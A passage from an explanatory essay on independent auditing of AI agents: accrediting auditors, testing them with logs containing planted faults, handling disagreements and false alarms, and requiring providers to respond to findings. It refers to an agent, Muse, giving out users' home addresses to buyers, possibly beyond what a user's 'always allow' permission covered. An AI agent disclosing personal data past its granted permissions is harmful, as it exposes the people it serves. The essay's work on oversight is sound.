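If anyone who claims to be an auditor can request logs, so can people who would misuse the data, as Aleksandr Kogan did when he passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica. Under the GDPR, national data-protection authorities or accreditation bodies can accredit organisations, for up to five years at a time, to certify how companies handle data. A similar scheme for agent auditors could require checks on their security, funding and conflicts of interest before they receive any records.

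The accreditor could test each auditor by giving it logs from invented accounts with known faults and counting how many the auditor finds. This would replace the guess of 0.3 with a measurement and show whether two auditors tend to miss the same faults. The accreditor could also plant unique phone numbers in the logs to detect leaks.

A single accreditor would again give companies one body to try to influence. If there were several, auditors could choose the most lenient. Publishing each auditor's test results would at least let outsiders notice when an accreditor had approved a bad auditor.

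### What if the auditors disagree?

Auditors can sometimes report different results and both be right. One might report that Muse gave invented buyers an address too early in 5 of 100 sales, while another finds no such case in 3,000 real tasks. The first was trying to provoke the fault, and the second's sample can rule out only fault rates above about one in 1,000.

False alarms also become more common as auditors multiply. If each of five auditors has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false report is 23%. Requiring two auditors to agree cuts this to 2%, but it also cuts the chance of confirming a real fault from 83% to 47%. A reasonable compromise would let one report start an investigation but require a second report, or direct evidence, before anyone imposes a penalty.

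Agreeing on the facts won't settle every dispute. Ten auditors could read Robb's log, agree on the time and wording of every permission, and still disagree about whether "always allow" covered his home address. Someone with authority has to interpret the rule, which in practice means a regulator or a court.

### Who has to act?

An auditor that finds a fault in Muse depends on Meta to repair it, or on a regulator with the right powers to order Meta to do so. With several auditors, each may publish its findings and assume that someone else will follow them up.

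Requiring providers to reply to auditors' findings would help. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must report it to someone with the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to explain what they will do, or why they will do nothing. Providers could be required to answer accredited auditors in the same way, with a copy to the regulator. A provider could still reject a mistaken finding, but would have to give reasons that other auditors could check.

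Fifty-six days is a long time if an agent is giving out home addresses, so someone would also need the power to restrict the agent during that time. In Britain, that could be the ICO, but Canada's privacy commissioner, whom Robb could have approached, can't order a company to change anything.
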